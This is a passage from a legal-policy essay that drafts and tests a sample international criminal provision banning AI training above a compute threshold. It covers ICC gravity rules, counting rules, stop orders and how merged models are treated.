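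Relying on gravity to narrow a vaguely defined crime would be bad for developers. If the crime were "developing dangerously powerful AI", a team building a tool to find flaws in a bank's software would not know whether it was covered, even after reading the case law on gravity. Judges weigh the factors together, case by case, and no factor has a fixed weight. In a 2018 ruling on sentences, the ICC appeal judges added that the gravity of a crime, the damage and the convicted person's role are not neatly separate categories. The Prosecutor and the judges disagreed for six years about whether ten deaths were enough, so a software team could hardly predict how they would assess a model that has killed nobody.

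Finding a case too minor also does not make the conduct lawful. The ICC judges stressed that the threshold concerns whether the Court exercises its jurisdiction, not whether it has any. The bank's software team would still have committed the crime as defined, and a country that had copied the definition into its own law could prosecute them. Article 53 also allows the Prosecutor to reconsider a decision not to investigate if new facts emerge.

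Article 22's rule on ambiguity applies to the definition of a crime, so it doesn't help the team with the gravity threshold. Under that rule, doubt about whether a run was "training" must benefit the accused. But judges decide whether a case is of "sufficient gravity" by weighing the factors, and so far they have usually resolved doubt in favour of hearing the case.

A judge cannot convict someone for conduct that the definition of the crime leaves out, however dangerous that conduct is. If merging two models does not count as training, for example, the judge would have to acquit even when the merged model could shut down a country's power grid.

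A definition that was clear but too wide would also make the gravity threshold hard to apply. By MIRI's count, dozens of models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so many companies could break a ban set at that level. If most of their models were harmless, most cases would be minor, whereas the Al Hassan judges assumed that minor cases would be unusual. Judges could either admit nearly all of them or make the threshold much stricter, which would effectively rewrite the crime after people had committed it.

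DeGuzman argues that judges who want to limit the Court's reach should do so by interpreting the provisions on jurisdiction, not through the "back door" of admissibility. Because this crime does not exist yet, its drafters can write the limit into the Court's jurisdiction. They could ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in a treaty that national courts enforce, and give the International Criminal Court jurisdiction only over runs above 10²⁵ FLOP or runs that continued after a written order to stop. National courts would then handle the secret run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP unless somebody had defied such an order.

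Gravity would then be part of the definition, so it would have to be as clear as the rest. Copying the word "manifest" from the crime of aggression would make the definition vague again, while requiring a multiple of the limit or a written order would give people clear warning of what is criminal. But companies could then plan runs just below the higher figure, and nobody could prosecute them in a country that had never passed its own ban.

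## A sample definition tested on six cases

The sample provision below combines the earlier choices. No state has proposed it, and its numbers are placeholders.

> **Article X: Prohibited AI training (illustration only)**
>
> **1.** It is a crime to train an AI model, or to have others train it, on any day when the model's total computation is above the limit in force on that day. The accused must have had the power to stop the training and must have known that the total was that high. If the limit fell during the run, the accused must also have known of the change or received written notice of it.
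>
> **2.** The Schedule to this article sets the limit and the counting rules. The limit may not be lower than 10²³ FLOP. No new counting rule may more than double the total for a method that developers already use.
>
> **3.** Paragraph 1 does not apply to training that the authority named in the Schedule approved in writing beforehand, if it stays within the terms of the approval.
>
> **4.** The Assembly may change the Schedule by a vote of two-thirds of its members, without an amendment under Article 121. It must publish each change with the date and its reasons. A change takes effect 30 days after publication. If a developer declared a run before publication and does not speed it up, the old Schedule applies to that run for 60 days after publication.
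>
> **5.** The Court may try a person only if the total was more than ten times the limit, the person planned for it to be, or the person continued the training after receiving the authority's written order to stop.
>
> **Schedule, first version**
>
> - The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP.
> - Count each operation once if it adjusts the model's parameters by training it on data or generates data for that training.
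> - Add any earlier training of the same model by the same developer.
> - Leave out tests of the model and abandoned runs that contributed nothing to it.

### Why the clauses take this form

Paragraph 1 applies day by day, so a run can become criminal after the limit falls, but its earlier days do not. ControlAI's British bill similarly treats each day of a continuing offence as a new offence. Sanders and Casar instead defined the crime by ability, an approach rejected here.

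Under paragraph 2, the Assembly sets the number, not an outside body of experts. The article leaves the number out so that the Assembly can change it without new ratifications, though not below a minimum that parliaments have accepted.

Paragraph 3 requires permission in advance instead of exempting harmless models automatically. The European Commission's guidelines show why an automatic exemption would be hard to apply. A large music model that sings lyrics meets their basic test for a general-purpose model because it can generate language, but the Commission excludes it for performing only a narrow set of tasks. An engineer who could face prison needs to know whether a run is allowed before it starts. The authority should publish a register of approvals so that the prosecutor can prove a run had no approval and the burden of proof does not fall on the accused.

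A formula could replace the vote in paragraph 4. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests regulators could set their threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, or review it twice a year. The formula might suit a regulator that wants to find the most advanced models, but it would be perverse in a criminal ban, because anyone who broke the law with a record-sized run would raise the limit for everyone else.

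The test in paragraph 5 uses a multiple and a written order instead of a general word such as "manifest". Any case that passed it would still have to meet the Court's general gravity threshold.

### The six results

In each case, the training takes place in a state that has accepted the article, and nobody has approved it under paragraph 3.

| Case | FLOP | Crime under paragraph 1? | Could the Court try it? | Does the result seem right? |
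|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret run far over the limit | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run just under the limit that produces a more dangerous model | 9.8 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| Two firms train separately and merge their models | 8 × 10²³ each | No | No | Not if they planned it |
| Run planned at 0.9 times the limit that ends at 1.1 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Only if somebody in charge knew | No | Mostly |
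| University run that passes a limit lowered a week earlier | 6 × 10²³ | Not if the university declared the run | No | Yes |
| New method that needs little computation | 5 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |

### Runs that go over the limit

The secret run lasts 100 days at a constant rate. It passes the limit after five days and ten times the limit after 50. Suppose inspectors find it on day 20, when the total is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Court can still try the chief executive, because paragraph 5 covers a person who planned to exceed ten times the limit. Without that provision, the Court could not try someone who planned a run this large if inspectors caught it early.

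Documents should exist to prove the plan, since *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that developers know one to three weeks before the main run begins that a model will pass a threshold. Judges would probably find the case grave enough, given the size of the run and the effort to hide it. Training a weather model of the same size would also be a crime under paragraph 1, which seems harsh. But its developer could have asked for approval, and judges could still reject the case as not grave enough.

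The run that ends at 1.1 times the limit shows why the mental element matters. A company rents 1,000 H100 chips for 29 days and expects them to average 36% of their peak speed, which would give about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. They average 44%, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If nobody notices until the run is over, nobody is guilty. But the total passes the limit on day 27, and if the chief executive sees this that day and lets the run finish, the remaining training is a crime. A national court could punish it if the country had copied the article into its own law, but the Court in The Hague could do so only if the executive had also ignored an order to stop.

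Even then, the prosecutor might fail to prove that the run was over the limit. *Training Compute Thresholds* found that estimates based on chip use and estimates based on a model's design differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One expert could therefore put this run at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another at 7.9 × 10²³. The paper recommends that regulators take the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which here is 9.3 × 10²³ and under the limit. A criminal court would have to ask how many operations the chips actually performed, and acquit if the company's logs did not show that the total was over the limit.

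Paragraph 1 also gives executives a reason to avoid looking at the logs. The European Commission expects companies to estimate the total before a large run and, if the estimate is under the threshold, to keep monitoring it during training. ControlAI's bill goes further by giving individuals a defence only if they show that they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Rome Statute does not allow such a burden on the accused, but a drafter could require the prosecutor to prove that the accused had failed to monitor the total. That would fix the problem, but some managers who were merely careless would also be convicted.

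The university group uses about 230 H100 chips and trains at 10²² FLOP a day for 60 days, starting on 1 May. On 23 May the Assembly publishes a new limit of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The group passes that limit at the end of 30 May, but it takes effect only on 22 June. If the university declared the run before 23 May, the old limit applies to it until 22 July, and the group finishes lawfully on 29 June. It can keep using the model because the article punishes only training.

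If the university had not declared the run, the last eight days would be a crime for a professor who knew of the change. The total would be only twice the new limit, so the case would stay in national courts. A professor who had not heard of the change would be innocent, which seems fair, but the same protection could cover an executive who had deliberately hidden a run. States could fix this by removing the protection from anyone who knew that the run was undeclared.

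When the European Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models after a public consultation, it explained that some of its earlier examples came from academic groups and non-profits and were not typical of the models it wanted to regulate. That is a sensible reason to choose a higher threshold, but exempting universities altogether would be easy to abuse, because a company could pay a university to do a prohibited run.

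### Dangerous models below the limit

A run just under the limit is lawful however dangerous the model turns out to be. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes an experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much computation as the original training. Suppose a company uses 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model and another 2% on similar training in computer security, for a total of 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose also that the model is then better at breaking into networks than some models that took five times as much computation. Judges would have to acquit without considering gravity, because the run is not a crime.

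Lowering the limit would not solve this, because there will always be a run just below the new one. Inspectors have more room to act. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. ControlAI's bill would let a minister order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law. Refusing without a reasonable excuse would carry up to two years in prison.

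The sample article could include a similar offence:

> A person also commits a crime by continuing to train or run a model after receiving a written stop order that names the model and gives reasons.

The wording would cover the company with the hacking model as soon as somebody noticed the danger. It would also cover a hospital manager who kept a harmless model running because patients depended on it, so a judge should be able to suspend an order quickly. Paragraph 5 would also need to change, because it lets the Court try people who ignore an order during training but not people who keep running a finished model.

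The new method that needs little computation is harder to deal with. It uses 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one two-hundredth of the limit. The Assembly could not lower the limit that far, because paragraph 2 does not let it go below 10²³ FLOP. An amendment that lowered the limit enough to cover this method would also cover many small developers.

MIRI's draft assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, ordinary progress would take almost five years to achieve what the new method does at once. MIRI accepts that its agreement would fail if approaches that need far less computing power succeeded, which is one reason it would also restrict research. The restricted topics include methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop systems capable of superintelligent performance. A crime defined in those terms would be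 nearly as vague as one covering work that "could lead to" superintelligence, and researchers often cannot know how efficient a method is until they have tried it.

A duty to report dangerous results would be more useful here than a wider crime. MIRI wants each country to have a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries, and ControlAI's bill would require ministers to protect people who report accidents after taking the required precautions. After a report, the authority could issue an order to stop. A researcher who said nothing and published the method would still commit no crime under the sample article. A precise definition leaves this gap because no drafter can set a fair limit for a method that nobody has invented.

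### Redrafting the rule on merged models

By agreement, two firms each train a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and then average the models' parameters. Neither firm trained above the limit, and averaging is not "training on data", so a court that read the definition strictly would acquit everyone. The danger may be modest, because *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that a merged model's abilities do not grow in proportion to the combined computation. But the firms deliberately avoided the limit, and twenty firms could do the same.

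The European Commission's rule for merged models suggests an obvious repair, which is to add a line to the Schedule:

> In the simple version, combining the parameters of several models counts as training, and the new model's total is the sum of their totals.

The two firms now reach 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and are guilty. A student who downloads four modified versions of DeepSeek-V3 and averages them on a single computer is also guilty. Each version took at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds even the higher threshold for a trial in The Hague, though judges would surely find the case too minor for the Court.

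The simple version can also count the same computation several times. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²³ FLOP, makes three copies, trains each copy with another 10²³ and averages the results. Some developers routinely merge parallel branches in this way. The chips performed 7 × 10²³ operations, but each branch has a total of 5 × 10²³, so adding the three totals gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ and puts the company over the limit.

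*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* offers a way to narrow the rule. It treats firms in a formal partnership as one developer and leaves out resources that anyone can obtain freely. It also suggests counting what developers themselves released in the previous six months, so that they cannot publish half a model to keep it out of the total. A line based on these ideas might read:

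> *Narrow version:* Combining the parameters of several models counts as training. The total includes, once each, the operations that the developer and anyone who agreed to the combination used to train those models. It excludes operations used to train models that others had made freely available, and models that the developer had made freely available more than six months before work on the new model began.

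| Who merges models | No rule on merging | Simple version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms by agreement, 8 × 10²³ each | Lawful | Crime | Crime |
| Student with four downloaded models | Lawful | Crime | Lawful |
| Company with three branches of one model | Lawful | Crime | Lawful |
| Two university groups writing a joint paper, 6 × 10²³ each | Lawful | Crime | Crime |
| Firm that adds a rival's freely available model to its own, 8 × 10²³ each, with no agreement | Lawful | Crime | Lawful |

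The narrow version still has odd results. If a firm publishes a model in January that was trained with 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and in May starts work on a second one using 4 × 10²³ FLOP, it commits a crime by merging them. A competitor that downloaded the January model and merged it with a model identical to the firm's second one would not commit a crime. Two firms could exploit this by publishing their models for each other to download, and the prosecutor would have to prove a secret agreement.

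The wording of the simple version would cover those firms, but the prosecutor would also have to prove that the accused knew how much computation went into someone else's model. EU rules address a similar problem. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company modifying another firm's model may use a fixed figure based on the legal threshold if it cannot be expected to know or estimate the original computation. A criminal court could not convict on such a substitute figure without giving up the knowledge requirement in paragraph 1.

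States should prefer the narrow version and include it in the Schedule from the start. Adding it later would raise the counted total for the two firms' merged model from almost nothing to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and paragraph 2 forbids a new counting rule that more than doubles a total. The narrow version would miss some firms that cooperate in secret, but the people it wrongly covers could usually protect themselves. The two university groups have to agree on the merger anyway and can apply for approval first, whereas a student averaging downloaded models at home is unlikely to know to apply.
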